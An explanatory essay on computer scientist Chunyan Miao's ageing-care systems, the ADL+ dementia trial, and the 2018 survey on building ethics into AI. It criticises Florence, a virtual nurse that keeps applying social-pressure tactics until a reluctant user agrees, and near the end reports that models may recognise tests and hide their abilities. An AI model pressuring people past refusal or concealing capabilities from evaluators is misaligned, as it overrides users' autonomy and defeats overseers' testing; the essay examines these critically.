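# Chunyan Miao and the survey "Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence"

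## Chunyan Miao's career and her AI systems for older people

Chunyan Miao is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore who works on artificial intelligence for older people and on software agents, which are programs that perceive their situation and choose actions towards goals. A multi-agent system has several agents, sometimes with people among them, whose actions affect one another. Miao also wrote *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of technical methods for making agents act ethically, with Yu, Shen and three others.

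Miao received her doctorate from NTU in 2003 and later chaired its School of Computer Science and Engineering, according to NTU's *Nanyang Alumni Awards 2021* (2021). In 2012 she founded LILY, the Joint NTU-UBC Research Centre of Excellence in Active Living for the Elderly, with the University of British Columbia and became its director. Her team there had 65 researchers, according to NTU's *Virtual tool, real impact* (2019). They worked on fitness games for people with Parkinson's disease, stroke or dementia, on smart-home technology, and on a platform through which seniors could offer their time and skills to others. The platform used crowdsourcing, which distributes tasks online to a large, changing group of people. Miao also worked with Han Yu, a colleague at NTU, on algorithms that assign crowdsourced tasks and recommend when workers should rest.

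She is also founding director of the Alibaba-NTU Singapore Joint Research Institute, which NTU calls Alibaba's first and largest outside China. As of 2026, NTU's *AI Faculty* lists her as Associate Vice President for capability building, President's Chair in Computer Science, co-director of the Centre of AI in Medicine and director of several joint institutes. In 2025 she received the Super AI Leader (SAIL) Award at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for her work on AI and healthy ageing (NTU, 2025).

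Most of this is group work, and Miao is often not the lead author. Han Yu is first author of the 2018 survey and of both papers on scheduling crowdsourced work. Zhiqi Shen of NTU, Cyril Leung of the University of British Columbia and Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts Amherst are frequent co-authors. Justin Chew, a geriatrician at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, is first author of the paper on the main trial of ADL+, Miao's dementia-prevention toolkit. Miao is the last author of that paper but is listed first among the people credited with conceiving the study.

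The survey's ethical terms apply directly to Miao's work with older people. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes, a deontologist by duties, rights and rules, and a virtue ethicist by the moral character it expresses, such as justice or courage. In an ethical dilemma, every available choice breaks some accepted ethical principle.

In a hypothetical case, a woman of 82 with early memory loss lives alone, has fallen twice, and refuses the motion sensor her son wants to put in her flat. He must either override her or fail to protect her. A consequentialist would weigh the falls the sensor might detect against her distress, and would probably install it. A deontologist would put her right to decide about her own home first, at least while she understands the choice. A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and kind son would do, which rules out a hidden sensor and may mean a long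 conversation with her.

### How ADL+ works

ADL stands for activities of daily living, the tasks a person must manage to live independently. In *ADL+*, Chew, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested a version with seven modules.

A phone app gives the user a daily schedule, which always includes one themed session of puzzles, word games or reminiscence, and three meals to log. A few times a week, the app also suggests drawing, singing or origami. The user photographs each meal, and an image-recognition network identifies the dish. The developers built a dataset of 140,000 pictures of more than 500 dishes for this purpose, because Singapore's food is so varied. The app then looks up the dish in a national nutrition database and compares the user's intake with recommended values.

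Other modules run at a community centre, where each user does two activities a week. One is a virtual house with mini-games about cooking, shopping, taking medicine or using the telephone. Another is a version of the trail-making test, a standard test of attention, which users play in front of a Kinect motion-sensing camera. The third is a table tennis game in which players answer questions by hitting whichever of two incoming balls has the right answer on it.

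A predictive model uses game scores and diet records to estimate the person's cognitive function, and the scheduling app adjusts the programme based on that estimate. The trial tested the whole package at once, so its results don't measure how accurate the estimates are. Chew and colleagues write that such prediction tools need more study before clinicians rely on them.

In its award announcement, NTU describes a larger system that includes several types of sensor and an AI companion for friendly interaction. The trial's seven modules include neither home sensors nor a companion, so the published evidence does not cover them. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports on a Singapore survey, led by Yow Wei Quin, of older people's attitudes to a social chatbot. The survey is relevant to whether people would use a companion, but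 not to whether it would benefit them.

NTU also said in 2025 that ADL+ runs in nine community centres and has supported over 10,000 seniors. In 2021, NTU quoted a health minister, Amy Khor, as saying that the same number of people had responded well to LILY's wellness games and ageing-in-place platforms. The 2025 figure may therefore count users of LILY's earlier products. The trial took place in nine centres and had about 150 participants.

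### What the trial found

Chew and colleagues recruited people aged 60 and over between September 2019 and December 2020. All of them had memory complaints, none had known dementia, and all were comfortable with smartphones. Seventy-five used ADL+ for six months, while 75 controls received printed material on diet, exercise and mental wellbeing. (NTU's *ADL+*, a project summary, gives 77 controls. That would fit the published count of 142 people finishing after ten dropouts, which 150 does not.)

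The researchers did not randomise participants. Pandemic rules limited numbers at the centres, and group assignment depended on the centres' capacity and people's availability. The controls were older and less educated, with poorer cognitive scores and more depressive symptoms. Chew and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

The main outcome was a composite score from several neuropsychological tests, measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores at the start of the study. The table shows the differences between the groups, with 95% confidence intervals for those that were significant and whose size appears in the paper's text.

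| Outcome | After six months of use | Three months after use ended |
|---|---|---|
| Composite test score | 0.17 (0.071 to 0.27) | Not significant |
| Processing speed | Significant | 0.21 (0.059 to 0.37) |
| Attention and memory | Significant | Not significant |
| Executive function | Not significant | Not significant |
| Activity index | 1.44 (0.33 to 2.56) | Not significant |
| Self-rated health, 0 to 100 | 4.06 (0.23 to 7.90) | 5.12 (0.81 to 9.43) |

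An effect of 0.17 standard deviations is small. About half of it comes from the ADL+ group improving (by 0.086) and the other half from the controls getting worse (by 0.087). The groups did not differ significantly on a short general test of cognition at either date, although the paper's discussion lists that test among the benefits. The paper's sample-size calculation also states that 62 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual formula gives roughly 11,000 per group, so either the printed figure is a typo or the calculation is wrong.

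The comparison with leaflets is probably a bigger problem. The ADL+ group had weekly outings to a centre and constant contact with research assistants during a pandemic, and the controls had neither. Company and attention could account for some of the gain, and the design cannot separate their effects from those of the software.

This matters for two public claims. NTU says that ADL+ achieved in six months outcomes "equivalent" to those of a two-year traditional programme. Miao went further in a GovInsider interview, *Prof Miao Chun Yan, College of Computing and Data Science* (2025), saying that the results "surpass" those of comparable two-year studies. No group in the trial followed a two-year programme, so both claims must rest on comparisons with other studies. The most likely comparison is with FINGER, a two-year Finnish trial of diet, exercise, cognitive training and vascular monitoring,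 which Chew and colleagues discuss without claiming to have matched it. FINGER randomised its participants. Both claims, especially Miao's, are also hard to defend because the advantage in the composite score had faded three months after people stopped using ADL+.

Better evidence should come from studies in Singapore. *Baseline characteristics of the SINgapore GERiatric Intervention Study to Reduce Cognitive Decline*, by Yap, Chen and colleagues, describes a large randomised trial of lifestyle programmes for older adults at raised risk of dementia. Lim Wee Shiong of Tan Tock Seng Hospital leads a successor study to ADL+. It runs until September 2029, according to *ADL+ 2.0*, a project page from GERI, the Singapore institute evaluating the study's costs and rollout. The trial-listing site TrialX describes one group with remote and on-site support, one with remote support only, and a control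 group. The investigators will randomise participants in clusters. They plan to enrol 255 people and expect the main data by August 2029, according to Tan Tock Seng Hospital's *ADL+2.0* registration. GERI's *World Brain Day 2026* (2026) confirms that the study was still under way in July 2026.

### Miao's design principles and the problem of consent

In the GovInsider interview, Miao said LILY designs its systems with seniors, caregivers, medical experts and community partners. She wants older people to live independently and with dignity in their own homes, and she said removing friction matters more than advanced algorithms.

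The trial gave mixed evidence on how easy the system was to use. The median user completed everything the schedule required on 95% of days, which is very high, but Chew and colleagues credit this partly to research assistants and centre staff who stood by to fix technical problems. Users rated the system's usability at 70.7 out of 100, where 68 is average. They complained of small graphics, unclear instructions and games with too many things to remember, and gave their lowest rating to how much they had to learn before they could start. Taking three meal photographs a day also requires a fair amount of effort.

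Consent is a harder problem. Every participant in the trial gave informed consent, and the researchers excluded anyone with known or suspected dementia. That was proper for a first trial, but the study therefore offers no guidance on the people whose ability to consent is most in doubt. Some users of a system that tracks cognition over years will agree to it while well and later lose the ability to understand what they agreed to. Someone then has to decide whether the old consent still holds, and whether the system should report to the user, a relative or a doctor. Miao did not address these questions in the interview.

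She did talk about monitoring at home. A senior living alone told her team that LILY's "unobtrusive" sensors had helped detect an early decline in her health, and that she now felt safe to stay at home. Monitoring seems to have protected this woman's independence, which is what the technology is for, but hers is a single case reported by the developer. Miao also did not mention that people forget about sensors they never notice, and that a person with failing memory may not know the sensors are there. Periodically reminding people and asking for their consent again would help, but it would bring back some of the friction that Miao wants to remove.

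### An agent built to persuade

Miao has worked on software meant to persuade reluctant older people to exercise and eat well. Kang, Tan and Miao built Florence, a 3-D virtual nurse that talks with users and recommends healthy habits, and described it in *An adaptive computational model for personalized persuasion* (2015).

Florence uses a model based on a psychological theory of two routes to persuasion. People who have the motivation and ability to think a message through take the central route, and respond to tactics that use logic, reasoning, examples, evidence and facts. People who lack them take the peripheral route, and respond to tactics that rely on returning a favour, liking the speaker, following what others do, staying consistent, deferring to authority, or wanting what is scarce.

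The program multiplies its estimates of the user's motivation and ability by weights and adds the results. A sum above 0.5 selects the central route, and anything else the peripheral one. Each tactic on the chosen route has a weight *w*, and Florence tries the unused tactic with the highest weight. After the user answers, the weight changes by

Δ*w* = α(1 − *w*)*r* − δ*w*

where *r* is the reward (1, say, if the user agrees and 0 if the user refuses), α is the learning rate and δ the rate of decay. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for illustration, a tactic at 0.5 rises to 0.7 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a refusal. A refusal also shifts the balance a little towards the other route. If the user does not respond at all, Florence tries the same tactic in another form.

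In an example from Kang and colleagues, a woman called Lucy declines to exercise, saying she is too old. The program treats this as low motivation and takes the peripheral route. Florence mentions that Lucy's friend Susan walks a lot, but Lucy still does not want to exercise. Florence then brings up Queen Elizabeth II, who does yoga at her age, and Lucy gives in.

Lucy had given a reason, and a good nurse might have asked about her knees or her balance. The program treated the reason as an obstacle and picked tactics that do not depend on careful thought. The implementation uses the user's health record to judge whether she is able to follow the advice, but in the underlying theory, ability means the capacity to think about the message. That difference matters a great deal for people with dementia, because if designers followed the theory faithfully, the people least able to weigh an argument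 would get the fewest arguments and the most social pressure.

The pilot study had 26 participants aged 56 to 75. Florence persuaded 17 of them (65%). A second nurse, Abby, who used only the tactic that users had named as best, persuaded 9 (35%). Users also found Florence less frustrating. Kang and colleagues call the higher persuasion rate significant but report no statistical test of it and no follow-up on whether anyone later exercised. Florence could try one tactic after another, so persistence may explain the result just as well as adaptation does.

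A consequentialist could still defend Florence, since gentle exercise is good for most people and the pressure is mild. The rights-based objection is to how the conversation ends. Kang and colleagues define persuasion as happening in "an atmosphere of free choice", and their general description allows the agent to pause, but their published algorithm repeats until persuasion succeeds and has no rule for accepting a refusal.

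Three years later, Miao co-authored "Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence", which set a stricter standard. It lists requirements for AI that tries to influence behaviour, including that the AI must not violate people's personal autonomy. The same section cites the Florence paper as an example of a persuasion agent but doesn't discuss whether Florence would meet this requirement.

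## The four kinds of method in the 2018 survey

Yu and colleagues wrote their survey for AI researchers, many of whom knew little about how to build ethical behaviour into a system. Earlier surveys dealt mostly with psychology, society and law. The most recent survey of technical methods, by Bruce McLaren, dated from 2006 and covered only programs that make decisions alone. Yu and colleagues reviewed newer papers from four leading AI conferences (AAAI, AAMAS, ECAI and IJCAI) and from well-known journals. They give no search terms or rules for excluding papers, so the selection rests on their judgement.

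Their table sorts 20 papers into four columns: three papers on exploring ethical dilemmas, eight on decisions by individual agents, five on collective decisions and four on interaction between people and AI. Two of the papers on collective decisions, a journal article and a conference paper by Munindar Singh, have the same title. One of the interaction papers is the group's own work on online courses.

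### Exploring dilemmas

GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson (2014), turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into general rules. Anderson and Anderson argue that ethicists agree about many cases even when they disagree about theory, and that machines should not make decisions in cases where ethicists genuinely disagree.

An ethicist enters a case into GenEth as a comparison of two actions. Each action gets a whole number for every relevant duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's.

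Two of the driving cases use three duties, scored in this order: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In one, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. Leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1) and taking over scores (1, −1, −1), so the difference is (0, 0, 2). In the other, the driver keeps drifting out of lane for no visible reason, so the car should take over, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). GenEth also reverses the signs of each difference to produce an example of the wrong verdict.

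It finds a rule using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every right example and no wrong one. It starts with a rule that accepts everything, then raises the minimum score for each duty until the wrong examples drop out. If a right example drops out too, it adds an alternative clause. It learns from these two cases that an action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or at least 1 point better on lane-keeping. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a duty or use a finer scale.

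The resulting rules are readable, and a user can trace each clause back to the cases behind it. They can also be obviously wrong. The rule learned from six driving cases includes a clause that makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on staying in lane, whatever its other effects. Suppose a driver can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving out of the lane. Staying in lane satisfies that clause, while swerving satisfies another clause about preventing harm, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are too few and expect more cases to refine the rule, but someone has to think of the missing cases.

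They tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%). About 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time; without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112 (85%). The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. That domain is the closest to Miao's work with older people.

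*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, that collects moral judgments from the public instead. Visitors see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups should die. The groups vary in size, age, sex, species, fitness and social status, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The site recorded 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people.

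Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a mainly Latin American one. Awad and colleagues point out that their visitors selected themselves and that the scenarios present every death as certain, although no real car could predict deaths with certainty. Popular preferences may also conflict with official ethics. Germany's commission on automated driving, for example, ruled out any distinction by age.

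Yu and colleagues write that the Moral Machine project, with feedback from 3 million participants, found that people want cars to sacrifice passengers to save more lives, but prefer other people's cars to do it. That finding actually comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The paper reports six online surveys of US residents, run between June and November 2015, before the Moral Machine existed. The samples ranged from 182 to 451 people and totaled 1,928.

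In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them. The Moral Machine could not have shown this contrast, because its visitors judge what a car should do, not which car they would buy.

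The figure of 3 million probably comes from the other paper that Yu and colleagues cite, *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan. That article includes the figure in a picture caption about the website but analyses none of the website's data. The finding still holds, but it comes from a sample less than a thousandth of the size that Yu and colleagues imply. They rightly warn that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do.

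### Decisions by individual agents

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier designed a four-step process by which an agent can judge its own actions and those of other agents. The agent first forms beliefs about its situation and goals (awareness), then works out which actions are possible and which are desirable (evaluation). Next, it applies moral values and rules to mark actions as moral or immoral (goodness). Finally, it chooses among them using ethical principles ranked in order of preference (rightness).

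Cointe (2016) applied the process to finance in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*. In a simple hypothetical case, a fund's agent has cash to invest and can buy shares in an arms maker or a solar firm. Both purchases are possible, and both are desirable because they should make money. The fund's owners believe that financing weapons is immoral, so the goodness step marks the arms purchase as immoral. Under one of Cointe's sample principles, an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral, so only the solar purchase is right.

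An agent judges another by running the process with whatever it knows of the other's beliefs and goals, which may be everything, something or nothing. Yu and colleagues object that the process does not measure how far an action falls short of being right or good. That could matter a lot in a dilemma, where the agent needs to find the least bad option. Designers also have to write down all the values and rules in advance.

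Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to spare designers that work. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. If the reward covers only the task, the program may learn to do harm while completing it. In one of their examples, a robot robs a pharmacy to get a drug.

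Their remedy is to record how people ordinarily behave, whatever they happen to be doing, and estimate how likely people are to take each action in each situation. The program then receives its normal reward *R* plus a correction *H*:

- *H* = −*c*ₙ*D* if the program favours the action more than people do and people almost never take it (their probability is below a threshold τₙ)
- *H* = +*c*ₚ*D* if the program favours the action less than people do and people nearly always take it (their probability is above a threshold τₚ)
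- *H* = 0 otherwise

Here *c*ₙ and *c*ₚ are weights that the designer sets. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's probabilities are from people's. It is the sum, over all actions, of the program's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the program's probability to people's.

Suppose a robot on its way to fetch milk can either run over a baby on the floor or go round. At this point in training it runs over the baby with probability 0.8, while people do so with probability 0.05. Then

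*D* = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95) ≈ 2.22 − 0.31 = 1.91

Suppose both weights are 1, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, and the normal reward is −1 for each step. With the correction, running over the baby earns −1 − 1.91 = −2.91, and going around it earns −1 + 1.91 = 0.91. Without the correction, both moves would earn −1, and the robot would take whichever route was shorter.

The correction shrinks as the robot's behaviour approaches people's. Once the robot runs over the baby 10% of the time, still twice the human rate, *D* is only about 0.02. If the direct route saves enough time, the robot could settle into running over the baby more often than people do.

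Wu and Lin tested the method on a version of this task, a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies, five of them crying and in need of comfort. With the correction, the robot ran over fewer babies and comforted more of the crying ones, with little effect on how fast it learned to reach the milk. It also comforted more than the simulated humans in the data, which came from random walks that obeyed Wu and Lin's own ethical rules 95% of the time. In a driving test, the simulated humans put avoiding wounded cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, a priority few real drivers would defend.

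The experiments show that the method can pass on good behaviour already present in the data. They don't test the assumption behind it, that most of what people do is ethical. The correction measures how common an action is. If most drivers speed, or most passers-by ignore a man who has collapsed, the method could teach a program to do the same and penalise it for behaving better than they do. Later researchers have tried other designs. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, cites several papers on multi-objective learning, in which ethics is an objective alongside the task.

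### Collective decisions

Singh's framework governs a group through norms. As Yu and colleagues describe it, each norm follows a template covering commitments, authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. Members, who may be people or software, take on roles that require qualifications, grant privileges and carry penalties for misconduct. They make decisions in their own ways and track one another's reputations, so the group can police itself without a central authority. The norms constrain everyone's behaviour, but each member still has to choose an action within those limits. The obvious weakness is that a group can adopt and efficiently enforce bad norms.

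Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built something that does select an action. They took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine and learned a separate model of each visitor. A list of 23 numbers, *x*, describes each outcome, for example how many people of each type are involved and whether they are crossing legally. Another list, β, holds the weight that the voter gives to each feature. The model puts the probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* at

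Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. For each voter, the learning step finds the β that makes that person's recorded choices most likely. Noothigattu and colleagues then average all the βs into one. In an emergency, the car multiplies this average β by the features of each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score. They intend this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

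The justification for calling this voting, even though nobody votes during the emergency, depends on a property called swap-dominance. Outcome *a* swap-dominates outcome *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is held by at least as large a share of voters as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged.

For example, suppose voters rank three outcomes with these weights:

| Ranking with *a* above *b* | Weight | Same ranking, *a* and *b* swapped | Weight |
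|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.30 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.20 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.20 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.10 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.15 | *c*, *b*, *a* | 0.05 |

In each row the left-hand ranking weighs more, so *a* swap-dominates *b*. Yu and colleagues define swap-dominance more loosely. They start by holding everything else fixed, but then compare every ranking that puts *a* above *b* with the "rankings that rank b higher than a", without saying which ones to pair. Taken literally, their definition would mean that *a* doesn't swap-dominate *b* here, because *c*, *a*, *b* (0.15) weighs less than *b*, *a*, *c* (0.20).

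Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in their model the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so any voting rule that meets some mild conditions will choose it, at least as a joint winner. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which gives points by rank. The car can therefore choose the highest-scoring outcome without holding an election.

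The averaged model picked the same winner as a fuller calculation over the individual voter models in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten, so averaging rarely changes the winner. These tests did not measure whether the voter models match real people, and many probably don't, because there were only about 14 choices per voter. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, 30 choices from each gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices gave 92.4%.

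The system can also choose against the majority. Suppose two voters lean slightly towards *x*, with β · (*x* − *z*) = 0.2 each, and a third leans firmly towards *z*, with −1. The average is −0.2, so the system picks *z*. A large number, positive or negative, means that a voter chooses consistently, so one consistent voter can outweigh two hesitant ones. The fuller calculation also picks *z*, so a high match rate does not show that the system follows the majority.

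Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that visitors may answer carelessly and that people disagree about whether gender or profession should affect who lives. They seem to have found a better use for the method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the problem well. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

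### Interaction between people and AI

For systems that try to influence people, Yu and colleagues draw three requirements from the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. The systems must respect personal autonomy, their benefits must outweigh their risks, and both must be distributed fairly among users. Designers can use these requirements as a checklist, but a program could not run them as a procedure. Yu and colleagues concede that measuring benefits and risks remains an open problem.

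The column's main experiment is by Oliviero Stock, Marco Guerini and Fabio Pianesi (2016). In their version of the trolley problem, a persuader urges someone to push a bystander onto a railway track, which would kill him but save five others. The persuader was either a station master, who has human authority, or a software agent, and used one of three strategies: an emotional appeal, a utilitarian argument about the number of lives saved, or a lie.

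Yu and colleagues report that participants had a strong negative attitude towards the software agent from the start, and that argument and lying "work better" than emotion. The results did not vary significantly by gender or culture. It isn't clear what "work better" means, but Yu and colleagues introduce the experiment as a study of how people perceive the ethics of persuasion, so it probably measured which strategies people found acceptable, not how many would have pushed in the trolley dilemma. A designer needs to know which it measured, because a lie might persuade very well and still violate the listener's autonomy. A trolley dilemma is also very different from the work of an agent like Florence, Miao's virtual nurse, which urges people to take a walk.

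### Does the classification work?

The columns overlap a good deal. The Moral Machine is in the first, but the voting system in the third uses its data. Cointe and colleagues' process is in the individual column, but agents in *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* use such a process to judge one another and decide how to cooperate. The interaction column includes a model by Cristina Battaglino and Rossana Damiano in which an agent feels "shame" when it breaks a moral value and becomes less likely to continue. Yu and colleagues remark that the model's decision process resembles the individual frameworks.

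Some of this overlap arises because the columns are based on different criteria. "Exploring dilemmas" is a stage of research in which people gather the judgements that a system will later use. The individual and collective columns are about who makes the decision, and the interaction column is about whom the system affects. Even the line between individual and collective is unclear. In an emergency, Noothigattu and colleagues' car decides alone, using a formula it already carries. Wu and Lin's robot also acts alone, using what it learned from many people. The main difference is that the car learns from people's stated judgements, while the robot learns from their behaviour.

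Sorting methods by who decides still has advantages. McLaren's 2006 survey covered only single agents, while the collective column covers groups of agents, which may need shared rules and ways of changing them even if each agent behaves well. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar whose paper is in that column, argues for both. The interaction column draws attention to the person a machine is trying to influence.

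The cost is that the classification hides the ethical theory and the technique behind each method:

| Method | Column in the survey | Source of the ethical judgement | Ethical basis | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Dilemmas | Ethicists | Duties | Logical rules learned from cases |
| Judgement process (Cointe and colleagues) | Individual | Designers | Any theory they can write as principles | Logical rules written in advance |
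| Ethics shaping (Wu and Lin) | Individual | People's observed behaviour | Common practice | Reinforcement learning |
| Norms (Singh) | Collective | The group | Obligations and sanctions | Rules and reputation |
| Voting (Noothigattu and colleagues) | Collective | Website visitors | Whatever each voter relies on | Statistical learning and averaging |

Yu and colleagues call the voting system consequentialist because it selects the best outcome. But "best" here only means most preferred, and a voter may prefer an outcome because the pedestrians were crossing legally or because they think the car should never swerve. Awad and colleagues explicitly allow for visitors who follow a simple rule of that kind. A column for ethical theory would have required Yu and colleagues to address this problem.

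*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a later survey, classifies systems by ethical theory and by the technical and non-technical sides of their implementation. This makes gaps easier to see. For instance, none of the five methods above is built on virtue ethics, although Cointe names Aristotelian ethics as a theory that the judgement process could include. But sorting by theory and technique alone would group an agent that steers a car with one that persuades a patient to accept treatment, if both used the same theory and the same kind of program. Losing the distinction between them would be a serious problem for Miao's work, where the user may be frail or forgetful.

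## What the survey said about AI risk and regulation, and its later use

Yu and colleagues discussed the dangers of highly capable AI in three sentences of their introduction. They wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to match and eventually exceed human abilities, was a major source of public anxiety, and that this anxiety "tends to be overreactions". Many people saw a self-aware, superhuman AGI as an existential threat, they wrote, but AGI was "still decades away". However, they added that driverless cars and other existing systems already gave researchers reason to take ethical safeguards seriously.

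Six authors wrote these words jointly. They cite a 2011 paper by Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime, on why people see machines as moral agents, for the claim about overreaction. They cite no source for "decades away" and don't say what AGI would need that the AI of 2018 lacked.

Miao does not appear to have said anything publicly on her own about AI safety, existential risk or governance. When GovInsider asked her in 2025 how AI could make government services more trustworthy, she described a chatbot that directs older people to the right service. Her dream project was a national network of homes, clinics and community spaces linked by "human-centred agentic AI", but she did not discuss what should limit such agents. *Ageing well with AI* (Su and Leong, 2022) quotes her on the promise of AI agents but not on their risks. She is also not among the contributors to two international agendas for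 safety research, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), although her NTU colleague Luke Ong helped to lead both.

### The forecast and the fear

Many AI researchers in 2018 would have agreed that AGI was decades away, which, taken literally, means 2038 at the earliest. Whether that holds depends partly on what counts as AGI. The 2025 Singapore Consensus defines it as AI that can do "most cognitive work as well as humans", including most economically valuable remote work.

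AI has moved a long way in that direction since 2018. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical abilities that could be misused, and developers use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. This falls short of most cognitive work, but it makes it much less safe to assume that AI will take until 2038 or later to get there. The statement could still prove right, but Yu and colleagues presented an uncertain forecast as fact.

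The claim about overreaction has held up less well. China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* (2026) notes that AI pioneers are among the supporters of an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. Their support makes it hard to treat the anxiety as a public misunderstanding, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

Yu and colleagues also describe the feared AGI as self-aware, but an AI that evades human control could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, behaviour that undermines control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For instance, a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. None of the survey's four research directions deals with keeping control of AI.

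The argument for safeguards on existing systems has lasted better, because it never depended on when AGI would arrive.

### Regulation and education

Yu and colleagues called for "a global and unified AI regulatory framework" as soon as possible, because driverless cars, autonomous weapons and cryptocurrencies were becoming a reality. They described all three as AI technologies, although cryptocurrencies are not. They cited Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith's proposal for global regulation but did not say who should write or enforce the rules.

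Two years later, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) found in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* that China, the United States and the European Union had each started work on AI governance, but that governments had taken no joint multinational action. Rules still differ between these jurisdictions. In 2026 the newsletter Pekingnology noted reports that China and the United States were preparing for talks on AI safety in mid-September, their first since President Trump returned to office.

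The argument for a unified framework is that many AI risks cross borders, so a country with strict rules can still suffer from another country's failures. Agreeing on one is difficult because countries compete and their people disagree about ethics. Yu and colleagues also wanted researchers to model how ethics differs between cultures, which is somewhat at odds with that goal. The two aims are compatible if the framework covers matters such as testing and incident reporting and leaves some moral choices to each country, but the survey does not discuss this.

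Yu and colleagues endorsed a proposal by Goldsmith, Emanuelle Burton and others to make ethics part of AI courses. They reasoned that AI researchers are used to calculating which choice has the best expected result, so consequentialism comes naturally to them but other ethical traditions do not. Learning about duties could help them decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Virtue ethics could help them think about what kind of people a technology encourages its users to become.

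Universities have since put a lot of effort into teaching people to use AI, which is a different aim. Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026) describes an agreement signed in October that supports NTU's target of embedding AI in 40% of its undergraduate courses by 2030. The agreement also covers AI safety, but Xinhua does not mention teaching ethics.

### What happened to the four research directions

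Yu and colleagues wanted better evidence than the self-reported preferences that the Moral Machine collects. They proposed studying AI's effects in different social, cultural and political settings, and suggested using transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one set of data to another. For example, a model trained on many moral judgements from one country might need only a few from a second country to represent that country's ethics.

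*Morality is Contextual* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using language models and probabilistic clustering, a way of grouping similar cases, to learn moral contexts from human data. For example, breaking a car window is usually wrong, but not if a child is trapped inside on a hot day. But knowing the context does not close the gap between what people say and what they do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to doing so by calling for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, in which developers would release a system gradually, as in clinical trials.

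Researchers now have a similar problem with machines. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) compares the value priorities in the output of 75 models with a human benchmark. But the 2025 Singapore Consensus warns that simple changes to an experiment can greatly alter the values a model seems to have. A model's stated values may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

The second direction was to revise "social contracts", including the rules about who is responsible when AI causes harm. A 2026 companion report to the Singapore Consensus covers managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including traceable identity and human oversight, and describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. It also says governance of these agents is only beginning.

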